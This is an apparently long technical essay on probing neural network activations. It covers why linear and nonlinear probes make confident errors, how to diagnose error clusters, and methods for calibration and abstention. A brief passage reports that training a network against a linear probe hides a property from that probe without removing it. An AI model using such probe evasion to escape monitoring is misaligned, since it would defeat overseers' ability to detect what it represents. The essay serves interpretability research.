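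No linear probe restricted to the plane could detect this uncertainty for all seven days. Suppose the definite sentences lie at the corners of a seven-sided figure, and the uncertain ones lie three quarters of the way from the center to each corner. Each inner point is then a weighted average of the corners, so its logit is the same weighted average of the corners' logits. If the probe gives all seven corners a positive logit, every inner point gets one too. A further dimension could solve the problem. Engels and colleagues note that the circle in GPT-2 is more like a cone, whose radius grows along a third direction. On a cone, a linear probe can read the radius from the position along the axis.

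The surrounding text can also cause probe errors in this plane. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 circle radii from that day's average, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this scatter came from the context moving all seven days together, and subtracting each context's average reduced it to 0.23 radii. The days keep their arrangement in each context, but the whole arrangement shifts, so a fixed boundary would no longer separate the right days.

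### Onion codes

A linear probe with two outputs can still recover everything in a circular code, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a code for which no linear readout works in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks stored a given token along the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence, and used the size of the vector to record the token's position.

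In a simplified version, the memory after three tokens is

h = e₁ + 0.1 e₂ + 0.01 e₃

where e₁ is the direction of whichever token came first, and so on. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution, removes it, and can then read the next. The researchers call this an onion representation because each layer has to come off before the one beneath is readable.

Suppose a linear probe has to detect whether the *second* token is B. If we ignore the third token, the position of h along B's direction is as follows.

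| Where B appears | Position along B's direction | Is the second token B? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | No |
| Second only | 0.1 | Yes |
| First only | 1 | No |
| First and second | 1.1 | Yes |

The answers alternate, so no single cutoff works, and weights on the other tokens' directions don't help because those tokens are interchangeable. A probe with the logit z = 60 × (position − 0.05) would correctly accept every sequence with B in second place, with a logit of 3. It would also wrongly accept every sequence with B in first place, with a logit of 57, so its wrong answers would be far more confident than many of its right ones.

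Csordás and colleagues tested for an onion code by trying to swap one remembered token for another. In networks with 64-dimensional memories, swaps based on a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, while swaps based on an onion code worked 87% of the time. Linear and ordinary nonlinear probes both failed to recover the sequence, but a probe that removed one token at a time recovered almost all of it. The failure of both a linear and a nonlinear probe therefore doesn't prove that information is missing.

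Lack of space is a plausible reason for the code. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many to give each its own perpendicular direction in 64 dimensions. Networks with 512 or more dimensions stored the positions in separate linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could appear in large language models, which also have to represent many more features than they have dimensions. However, they tested only recurrent networks on this one task.

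### A feature hidden in plain sight

A 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, featured a small text classifier that detects eight properties, such as whether a sentence mentions food, a person or a country. It detects each with more than 95% accuracy. Linear probes on the 64-dimensional activations of one of its layers reached an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For "country", the linear probe's AUROC was 0.487, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.987.

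One published solution found that whether a sentence mentioned a country was encoded by the activation's distance from zero along an axis close to the direction for food. Country sentences lay closer to zero on either side, while the sign of the position showed whether the sentence mentioned food. A probe that could use squares and products of the main coordinates reached 0.973, and nearly all of its success came from this axis. The squared position on the axis alone separated country sentences from the others with an AUROC of 0.976. The solution also checked other explanations and found that "country" wasn't an XOR or other simple combination of two of the remaining properties, and that the country sentences didn't form a single cluster.

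For example, suppose we train a linear country probe only on sentences about food. If f is the position on the food axis, the probe could learn the logit z = 6 − 3f (the numbers are invented).

| Sentence mentions | f | Logit | Probability of "country" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and a country | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Food only | 3 | −3 | 0.05 |
| A country only | −1 | 9 | 0.99988 |
| Neither | −3 | 15 | Over 0.9999 |

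The probe classifies every food sentence correctly. On non-food sentences it always answers "country", and it is most confident when the sentence mentions no country. Unlike in Othello, the cluster is shifted as well as reversed, so flipping the output wouldn't fix the errors. A linear probe trained on all four groups performs at chance, as in the puzzle.

The solution attributes this arrangement to a shortage of space. That explanation is less convincing here than for the onion codes, because eight properties fit easily into 64 dimensions. It is also unclear from a puzzle network how often language models do the same. The solution also describes a second network, trained to produce such a code with a penalty whenever a linear probe could detect "country". The linear AUROC fell to 0.519, but a nonlinear probe still reached 0.974, and the network still classified 94.9% of the sentences correctly.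 Training a model against a linear probe can therefore hide a property from that kind of probe without removing it.

### Predicting success before the answer

Evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem from its activations before it wrote anything. They ran OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. They counted a maths problem as solved if the most common of five answers was correct, and a coding problem as solved if at least one of five attempts was correct. On a separate set of competition problems, they trained probes to predict the share of attempts that would succeed and scored the predictions by rank correlation.

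| Task | Reasoning effort | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Low | 0.78 | 0.79 | AUROC |
| Maths | Medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | AUROC |
| Maths | High | 0.64 | 0.76 | AUROC |
| Code | Low | 0.71 | 0.65 | AUROC |
| Code | Medium | 0.67 | 0.59 | AUROC |
| Code | High | 0.69 | 0.64 | AUROC |
| Competition maths, success rate | High | 0.40 | 0.11 | Rank correlation |

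Lugoloobi and colleagues think the result for maths at high effort means that the information is still present but has become less linearly separable. That is possible, but the other results don't support a general trend. The nonlinear probe did slightly worse than the linear probe at medium effort, worse on code throughout, and much worse at predicting success rates at the same high effort.

Chance could also explain a good part of the gain. The maths figures average three datasets, one of which, AIME-2025, has only 30 problems. A difference of 0.36 on that dataset alone would produce the whole gap of 0.12. At high effort the model solved 92% of the maths problems, which left few failures to learn from.

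Nonlinear probes can underperform for reasons unrelated to how the network encodes a property. On code, the nonlinear probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.56 and the linear one 0.91. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.89 and 0.90. A small neural network can imitate a linear probe, so the nonlinear probe that scored 0.56 probably overfitted or trained badly. A fair comparison has to rule out both these failures and probes flexible enough to compute the answer themselves.

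There is little sign that nonlinear probes detect truth better than linear ones. The two kinds performed similarly on unusual wording in Haller and colleagues' tests and on negation in Bao and colleagues' tests.

### What steering shows about reading

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) also challenges the hypothesis, using experiments on steering, which means adding a vector to a language model's activations to change its output. Many researchers expect a longer steering vector to have more of the same effect, and the sum of two vectors to combine their effects.

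Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the length of the vector. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third one.

These results bear only indirectly on linear probes. A probe's success depends on where real inputs place the activation h, while the effect of steering depends on how the later layers respond to h + v, which may be a point no input would produce. On the food axis, for example, a sentence that mentions only food starts at f = 3. Subtracting 2 moves it to 1, where the classifier detects both food and a country. Subtracting 4 moves it to −1, where it detects only a country, and subtracting 6 moves it to −3, where it detects neither. Steering along this one direction therefore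 has three different effects at three lengths, yet a linear probe can read "food" perfectly from the axis and can't read "country". So a finding like Hewitt's is compatible with a linear probe either succeeding or failing.

Steering that works as expected is also weak evidence about what a network represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, so a vector that steers successfully needn't be the direction the network uses. Lee and colleagues describe a proof that links measuring a concept with a linear probe to changing it with a steering vector, but the proof covers only the last layer.

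Hewitt's vectors could be considered artificial because he searched for them specifically. He replies that vectors from averages or sparse autoencoders are no more natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. That is a reasonable challenge for steering, but probing has a fairly clear standard, which is whether real inputs produce such activations. Hewitt grants that linear probes work well and that some directions may be truly linear. Still, his results give a further reason to distrust extreme logits, because moving further along a direction may not add more of the same property.

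### An argument against every truth probe

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that no probe can capture truth completely. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all its own sentences. Jansma considers the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence describes the output correctly, so it is true and the probe is wrong. If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence describes the output incorrectly, so it is false and the probe is wrong again. The argument doesn't depend on weights or directions, so it applies equally to a nonlinear probe, as Jansma acknowledges, and to a person who has to answer "true" or "false" to a sentence about their own answer. Despite the title, the argument gives no reason to prefer a nonlinear probe.

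The argument holds for any fixed probe that must label every sentence true or false, provided the sentence clearly refers to that probe. It shows only that such a probe makes at least one error, which needn't be a confident one, because the probe could give the sentence a probability of 0.49. A probe that can abstain can avoid the error by leaving the sentence unlabelled. Its score then doesn't evaluate to FALSE, so the sentence is false, but the probe hasn't mislabelled it.

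Jansma also considers truth scores between 0 and 1. "This sentence is not true" then has a consistent score, because its score x must satisfy x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/2. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, it is true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or more, it is false and should score 0.

As an illustration, Jansma trained a linear probe on Qwen3.5-4B's activations for 120 sentences. The probe got 94% of 36 new sentences right and correctly handled "This sentence is written in English", but its scores on sentences about the probe were scattered. The scatter adds little to the logical argument, because the model had no information about a probe trained on it afterwards. Its activations couldn't reflect that probe's output, and the scores probably depended on incidental wording. The argument also can't explain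 the error clusters on negated city statements or role-played answers, since none of those sentences refer to a probe.

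## What does a group of confident errors show about the representation?

When a probe's confident errors are concentrated on one kind of input, a nonlinear encoding is only one of at least six possible explanations. The labels may be wrong, or the model may lack the information. The probe may have learned a confounder even though a better direction exists. The model may store the property along different directions in different contexts, in a nonlinear form, or at a layer or token that the probe doesn't read.

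### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Pattern to expect inside the cluster |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Reversed if nearly all the labels are wrong, mixed if about half are, but not a clean shift |
| The model lacks the information | Mixed, or reversed if the model has learned something false instead |
| The probe learned a confounder | Shifted, reversed or mixed, depending on how the confounder varies within the cluster |
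| The direction differs between contexts | Mixed if the two directions are perpendicular, reversed if they point in opposing ways, with or without a shift |
| The encoding is nonlinear | Often mixed, but reversed if the training data covered only part of the code, as in Othello |
| The information is at another layer or token | Usually mixed, but reversed if the probe reads an intermediate result that runs against the property |

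A short calculation explains the entry for wrong labels. Suppose the probe separates true from false statements perfectly, but a share m of the statements under each label is mislabeled. The AUROC measured against those labels is then about 1 − m. An AUROC near 1 inside the cluster therefore means that most of the labels there are right.

The entry for directions that differ between contexts follows the same rule as negated statements, where the angle between two directions determined the ranking. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives this rule for networks that process squares and circles in two colours. Once any overall shift is removed, a shape probe trained on red examples works on blue ones to the extent that the shape directions for red and blue align.

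A shifted cluster is the easiest to interpret because the old probe already ranks its statements correctly, so the information is present and linearly decodable. A mixed cluster is the hardest, since any of the six explanations could account for it.

### The tests in order

The tests below run roughly from cheap to expensive. The cluster has to include every input with the shared structure, not just the errors.

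| Test | What the outcomes support |
|---|---|
| 1. Recheck the labels | If many are wrong, the fault is in the dataset and the probe may be right. |
| 2. Compute the old probe's AUROC inside the cluster | Near 1, the old direction works and the cutoff is wrong. Near 0, the probe tracks something that runs against the property here. Near 0.5, the cause is still open. |
| 3. Train a new linear probe on part of the cluster and test it on the rest | Success means the property is linearly decodable there, so the old w was unsuitable. Failure leaves missing information, a nonlinear encoding or the wrong location. |
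| 4. Train one linear probe on the cluster and the original data together | Success means a single w can serve both. If only separate probes succeed, the direction probably depends on the context. |
| 5. Train a nonlinear probe on the same activations | Success where linear probes fail suggests a nonlinear encoding, or a probe that computes the answer itself. If both fail, the information may be absent from that location. |
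| 6. Try other layers and tokens | Success means the old probe read the wrong place. Failure everywhere suggests that the model lacks the information, especially if its answers are wrong too. |
| 7. Change the activation along the new direction | A matching change in the output is evidence that the network uses the direction. No change is weak evidence that it doesn't. |

Results can fall between these outcomes. On five-city counts, a new linear probe recovered only part of what the old one missed, so more than one explanation may apply.

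The AUROC test only works if the cluster contains both classes. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports tests of five kinds of probe for malicious inputs on 29 datasets, each left out of training in turn. On one dataset, all five probes were less than 3% accurate, which the paper attributes to a drift in the scale of the scores. But 22 of the 29 datasets contain only malicious or only benign inputs, and on a dataset like that, near-zero accuracy is equally consistent with a reversed cluster and a shifted one.

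A joint probe can succeed even if the network stores truth along different directions in ordinary sentences and in the cluster. Suppose these directions are u and v, with equal length and an angle θ between them. A joint probe can point along u + v. In each group, true and false statements are then cos(θ/2) times as far apart along the joint direction as along that group's own direction.

| Angle between u and v | Separation in the cluster along the old direction u | Separation in both groups along u + v |
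|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 180° | −1 | None |

When u and v are 120° apart, the old probe ranks the cluster backwards, but a single linear probe can still classify both groups if the activations aren't too noisy. A successful joint probe therefore shows that a suitable w exists, but the network may still use two directions. The joint probe has no signal to use only when u and v are exact opposites and truth doesn't also appear along some third direction.

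### Why label mistakes gather among confident errors

Wrong labels are unusually common among a good probe's confident errors. Suppose 3% of the labels in a set of 1,000 statements are wrong, at random. The probe is confident about 800 of the statements and gets 99% of them right. It is less confident about the other 200 and gets 70% of those right.

Among the 800 confident predictions, 24 are for statements with wrong labels. The probe classifies nearly all of these statements correctly, but its predictions count as errors because they don't match the labels. It makes only about 8 real mistakes in this group, so three quarters of its apparent confident errors are label mistakes. Among the 200 less confident predictions, label mistakes account for about 4 of 62 apparent errors.

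*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) turns this idea into a method for finding wrong labels. For each class, the method averages the probability that a classifier assigns to that class over the examples labelled with it. If the average for "true" is 0.9, the method flags any statement labelled "false" to which the classifier assigns at least a 0.9 probability of being true. The probabilities must come from a classifier that wasn't trained on that statement. This matters for linear probes because a probe with more dimensions than training examples can fit a wrong label perfectly, and the method would then miss it.

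The method only flags possible label errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied it to ten popular datasets of images, text and audio and showed each flagged example to five people. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, but the reviewers confirmed only 51% of the flags. The confirmed share ranged from 54 of 275 flags on a set of small photographs to 82 of 93 on a set of newsgroup posts. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch, on the same photographs, between the errors people recognise and those the method finds.

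Error clusters are a particular problem for the method because its proofs assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class, not on its content. In a reversed cluster, the labels can all be right and the probe wrong, and the method would then flag as mislabeled every statement the probe is confident enough about. Anyone who accepted those flags would delete the evidence of the probe's failure. It is safer for people to check the labels without seeing the probe's scores, and to include a sample of statements the probe got right.

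Truth datasets built from templates can contain systematic mistakes. If the list of cities includes only the Valencia in Spain, the dataset will label "The city of Valencia is in Venezuela" false, though Venezuela also has a Valencia.

### Control tasks

A new probe that succeeds inside the cluster may have learned to solve the task from surface features. Hewitt and Liang use control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, to measure how easily a probe can do this. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, selectivity was 26.0 percentage points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one.

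Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity. For a truth probe, one could give each city a random label, use that label in every sentence about the city, and test the probe on new sentences about the same cities. A probe that does well on this task could also succeed in a cluster by memorising cities.

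Selectivity also affects comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). It may have been more accurate only because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer. A small improvement from probing another layer is therefore weak evidence that the original layer was the wrong choice.

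Hewitt and Liang also trained ten probes of each kind and compared their mistakes by hand. The linear probes more often took adjectives for nouns, as with "rental" in "rental equipment". The nonlinear probes labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probes mostly avoided. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detects the final "s" and the proper name separately and then combines them. If so, its extra flexibility produced an error that doesn't reflect how the network represents the word. A nonlinear probe that corrects one cluster of errors can therefore create another, which only a comparison of errors across the whole test set would reveal.

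### Floors and ceilings

A probe's score also depends on how much the input gives away and how much it could reveal at best. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes measuring both. The floor is the score a predictor gets from some simple description of the input, such as its wording. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The probe's share of the room between them is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

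The floor is near chance for most truth datasets, but it is 0.97 to 0.99 for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A probe trained and tested on such statements can therefore show almost nothing beyond what a classifier could learn from their wording. The same kind of text classifier scores 0.49 when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, while the published truth probes score 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94, which is much better evidence that the probes read something from the network.

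A probe's score can fall because the ceiling fell, even if the representation is no worse. In one experiment, small networks combined the results of several simulated studies and had to infer how much the studies really differed. A probe for the total precision of the evidence explained 64% of the variance on familiar data and 40% on a new kind of data. Between the two, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network still extracted about the same share of what was available.

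Each cluster should have its own floor and ceiling. If typos make a city's name unreadable, no probe can recover the truth of the sentence, and a low score doesn't count against the network. But nobody knows the exact ceiling for most language data. The paper sets it to 1 for the published language-model probes, which can make U too low. The floor depends on which simple description the researcher uses, so they should choose it before seeing the probe's scores.

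Even a high U doesn't show that the network stores the property as a direction. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated networks whose inputs depended on two hidden coordinates. Linear probes recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from both trained and untrained networks once the networks were about 100 units wide. But when the paper tested the reverse, predicting activations from coordinates, the coordinates explained about 99% of the variance in the widest networks with one form of training and about 20% in the widest untrained networks.

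This reverse test is too strict for truth probes, though. The chosen properties pass only if they account for most of the variation in the activations, and a language model represents so much else that truth would probably fail even if a direction represented it well. Kutluozen and colleagues also test whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another, and that test is easier to apply to language.

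### When a nonlinear probe does better

For a fair comparison, the nonlinear probe should use the same layer and training examples as the linear one. Mishra and colleagues did this, using a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 128 units and stopping training when performance on held-out examples no longer improved.

A clear gain from using a nonlinear probe can be informative. Lee and colleagues describe a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. But a linear probe's failure often doesn't mean that the information is encoded nonlinearly. In *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of concept probes on three language models, the concepts that were hard for linear probes were also hard for nonlinear ones. Some concepts failed its linearity test, which requires the linear probe to come within 0.02 AUROC of the nonlinear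 one, even though both probes were near chance. Such a small advantage is weak evidence that the model encodes the concept nonlinearly.

### The sequence applied to sycophancy

Ying and colleagues' results on sycophantic answers cover most of these tests. Their labels can count a correct answer as a lie, so they repeated the analysis using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Every lie was then also a false answer. The results were essentially the same, so mismatched labels don't explain the failure.

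The old truth probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, so this is a mixed cluster. A new linear probe trained on sycophantic and honest answers scored above 0.95 in cross-validation, and the joint probe also worked on these answers. These results rule out missing information as the main explanation. Nor is a nonlinear encoding needed to explain the errors, although Ying and colleagues didn't try nonlinear probes.

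The location wasn't the problem either, because the new probe succeeded at the same layer. They had chosen layer 33 and averaged over the answer's tokens because that worked best for transfer among the five kinds of truth. The remaining explanations are a confounder in the old probes and a direction that changes with the context. The narrower directions they found after removing the shared ones favour the second explanation, but both can be partly right.

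It is less certain what the new probe detects. In this dataset the model's final answer always matches the user's, so the honest cases are those where the user proposed the model's first answer. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting a conflict between the user's proposal and the model's first answer, without detecting anything about lying. Probing the activations just before the model answers would help test this. If that probe did equally well, the conflict alone might be enough for the new probe to succeed.

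In the intervention experiment, pushing a smaller model along the direction learned from sycophancy narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers even more than pushing it along the general truth direction. But the experiment used only factual questions, so it doesn't test whether any of the directions affect sycophancy.

### Decoding is not use

A linear probe can detect a state that steering fails to correct. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each medical exam question ten times. Liu labeled a long wrong answer "overthinking" if at least 60% of the answers to that question were right. A linear probe on the last token distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. This is modest, since always guessing "other" would give 66.7%, and the AUROC was 0.672.

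Liu then tried 29 ways of adding fixed directions to the activations on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the conditions Liu examined closely, but it made right answers wrong at least as readily as it corrected wrong ones. The same procedure changed the model's refusals when Liu used a refusal direction, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

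The network uses something along the overthinking direction, since removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The direction may overlap with others that the model needs to answer medical questions, or correct reasoning may itself depend on it. But shifting activations along the direction by a fixed amount doesn't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

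Timing may also contribute, because the probe reads the last token, when the answer is already complete. A probe at the end of the prompt could barely detect overthinking, with 54.4% accuracy against a chance level of 50%. A small neural network trained to adjust the activations did raise accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). This is a hint that a more flexible intervention could work, but it is one positive result among many attempts.

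The comparison with random directions comes from amnesic probing, which *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) traces to work from 2021. Amnesic probing removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on behaviour, then removes the same number of random directions as a control. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a similar idea to features found by sparse autoencoders. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output depended on changed the output much more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score but not the model's behaviour.

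A failed intervention is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best probe direction wasn't the best steering direction. Directions closer to the difference between the class means worked better for steering. If steering along a logistic regression's weight vector w does nothing, the difference-of-means direction is worth trying next.

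*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) then recommends intervening on several directions together. In one of its models, even this had no selective effect, although a probe at the same layer was informative. By contrast, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a decodable language direction reliably changes the language a model writes in. Removing the direction doesn't fully erase the language, so the model must also represent it elsewhere.

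### Patterns found after the fact

All these tests assume that the cluster is real. Someone who looks for what a few confident errors share will often find something. Suppose a reader checks eight errors for 50 features unrelated to the errors, such as "mentions a number" or "contains a comma", each present in a fifth of all sentences. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one appears in five or more of the eight errors is about 41%. Reading errors is a good way to form a hypothesis, but testing it requires new inputs with the feature, including ones that the probe may get right.

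Even a larger cluster can give a misleading AUROC. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct biographies in which one year was wrong and asked it to split them into separate claims. The model restored the real year in 108 claims and copied the wrong one in 62. Yen tested whether a probe trained on other conflicts between a text and a model's memory could tell the two groups apart.

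If a probe's scores were unrelated to the groups, its AUROC would fall between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of samples of this size. But at the last layer, random directions in activation space had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. The two groups of claims probably differ in many ways, so almost any direction separates them to some extent, and chance determines which group scores higher. In a related comparison, Yen's probe scored 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11, which would suggest reversed clusters if random directions had not produced values just as extreme.

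A confidence interval measures how much the AUROC would vary with another sample of claims. It doesn't measure how well another arbitrary direction would have done, so a narrow interval doesn't solve this problem. The trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. After correction for the 21 layers tested, that was the only layer where it beat random directions, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. Yen had decided beforehand that the probe would have to beat them at half the layers or more, so the claim of a general signal failed.

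New probes trained directly on the claims scored at least 0.96 at every layer. They did equally well at telling which of two versions of the biographies a claim came from, a distinction unrelated to the conflict. So success with a new probe means little if the two classes also differ in some trivial way. A careless data split, on the other hand, made accuracy misleadingly low. When the two versions of a training example fell on different sides of the split, accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%. Keeping them together raised it to 56% and removed the apparent reversal.

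## Can confident errors be found in advance, flagged or repaired?

The tests for separating explanations start from a cluster somebody has already noticed. A developer about to deploy a probe has a harder problem, because the next cluster may involve a feature nobody has checked.

### Matched pairs

The most direct way to look for a cluster is to write matched pairs of statements that differ in only one feature, such as the writing style, the speaker's name or the word "not". Differences in subject or difficulty then can't explain a change in the score. The medical answers in four writing styles were matched in this way.

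If an edit doesn't change whether the statements are true, the probe's logits should barely move, and any movement shows whether the cluster is shifted, reversed or mixed. If the edit reverses their truth, as adding "not" does, each logit should change sign.

Matched pairs can also provide evidence that confident errors are rare. If 300 independent pairs produce no confident error, the true rate for that kind of change is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce no errors in 300 pairs only about 5% of the time.

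But matched pairs only test features that someone has thought of, and changing one feature at a time misses errors that occur only when two features are combined. A probe might classify negated statements and role-play correctly but fail on negated statements within a role-play. With ten features, there are 10 single changes to test and 45 combinations of two.

### Opposite faults that cancel

Measuring calibration over a whole test set may not reveal an unsuspected cluster of inputs on which the probe is overconfident. Suppose a probe makes 200 predictions with confidence 0.80, 100 in each of two clusters. It gets 65 right in the first cluster and 95 in the second. Overall it is right on 160 of 200, or 80%, so its expected calibration error is 0. Yet it is overconfident by 0.15 in the first cluster and underconfident by 0.15 in the second. Neither temperature scaling nor any other correction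 that uses only the score can fix this, because both clusters have the same score.

Good overall calibration limits how large a hidden cluster can be. If a probe is right on 95% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.95, a cluster it gets entirely wrong can make up at most 5% of them, and a cluster it gets half wrong at most 10%.

### Searching for regions of miscalibration

Several methods automatically search for subgroups, usually groups of similar inputs with a high error rate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead look for regions where confidence is too high or too low. Two regions with the same accuracy can differ in this way. Their method needs only the inputs, the stated confidences and whether each prediction was right.

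1. For each example, subtract the confidence from the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong prediction at confidence 0.95 gives −0.95, and a right one gives 0.05.
2. Use a small neural network to map each input to a point in a new space. For language models, the input is the last token's activation at the final layer.
3. Around each point, average the differences from step 1, giving nearby examples more weight.
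4. Train the network to make the squares of these averages as large as possible. Mixing overconfident and underconfident examples makes the averages cancel, so training pulls them apart. A penalty for sparsely populated neighbourhoods stops the network from isolating each example and fitting noise.
5. Choose the settings that most improve the probabilities on validation data when the local average is added to each one.
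6. On new test data, mark regions with an average below −0.05 as overconfident and those above 0.05 as underconfident.

On the artificial dataset with three groups, whose errors cancelled overall, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true miscalibration. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tried 12 base language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worse of the two kinds of region exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06. Those regions contained 41% of the test examples on average.

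Correcting confidence separately in each region reduced the error in both kinds of region without harming predictions that were already well calibrated. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the scores, improved calibration overall but often made the well-calibrated predictions worse.

These experiments used the models' own probabilities, so the method is untested on linear probes. It also needs a lot of labelled data. The smallest dataset had about 12,000 examples, compared with 1,594 plain city statements in the negation experiments. The method could work on a probe only if the activations contained some information about which region an input belongs to. Even then, the corrected probe would no longer be linear, and someone would still have to work out what the inputs in a region have in common.

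### Calibration within subgroups

A developer who knows the relevant groups can require the probe to be calibrated within each one. Multicalibration extends this requirement to a large collection of groups that may overlap, such as negated statements, medical statements and negated medical statements. One procedure repeatedly finds the group and confidence level with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, then adjusts the predictions there.

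The simplest version fits Platt scaling separately for each group, and the fitted parameters help diagnose the cluster. The table applies this to the idealised clusters described earlier.

| Cluster | Fitted scale | Fitted shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted upwards | Positive | Negative | Corrects the errors |
| Reversed | Negative | Near zero | Swaps the labels and corrects the errors |
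| Mixed | Near zero | Near zero | Lowers confidence to about 0.5 but leaves the errors |

Success in the first two rows shows that the old direction still separates true from false within the group, but not why the scores moved or changed order. In a mixed cluster, calibration removes the confidence without making the probe more accurate.

Subgroup calibration requires labelled examples from every group and a way to tell which group a new input belongs to. Sentences containing "not" are easy to identify, but long conversations in which the model has gradually adopted a role are hard to identify. Calibrating fifty groups at ten confidence levels, with 100 examples per level, would require 50,000 labelled examples if the groups didn't overlap.

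### Abstaining with a guarantee

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to let a truth probe abstain. The method limits how often the probe rules out the correct label. A simple version measures a label's misfit as 1 minus the probability the probe assigns to that label. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration statements, the cutoff is the 90th smallest misfit among the statements' correct labels. The probe answers only if exactly one label's misfit is at or below the cutoff.

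The guarantee requires the new statement to be exchangeable with the calibration statements, meaning that every ordering of the 100 statements is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and the probe doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. The new statement's misfit is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument fails if the new statement comes from a cluster missing from the calibration set.

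Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all statements. If 10% of statements are negated, a probe could keep the correct label for every affirmative statement, rule it out for every negated one, and still have 90% coverage. The 10% miss rate is also a share of all statements, including those on which the probe abstains. If the probe answers only half the time, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong.

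Setting a separate cutoff for each group makes the guarantee hold within each group. In the worked example on negation, the probe gave true negated statements a 0.12 probability of being true. The wrong label "false" therefore has a misfit of 0.12, and the correct label "true" has a misfit of 0.88. With a cutoff of 0.20 from affirmative statements, the probe would confidently answer "false". Calibrating on negated statements would raise the cutoff to 0.88, so both labels would remain and the probe would abstain.

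Abstention can stop confident errors in any known cluster, but it doesn't provide the right answers. Because it works whatever caused the errors, we can learn little from its success about how the network encodes the property.

### Flagging unfamiliar activations

Anomaly detection doesn't need a list of groups. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d between an activation h and the average μ of trusted activations, which takes account of how much those activations normally vary:

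d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

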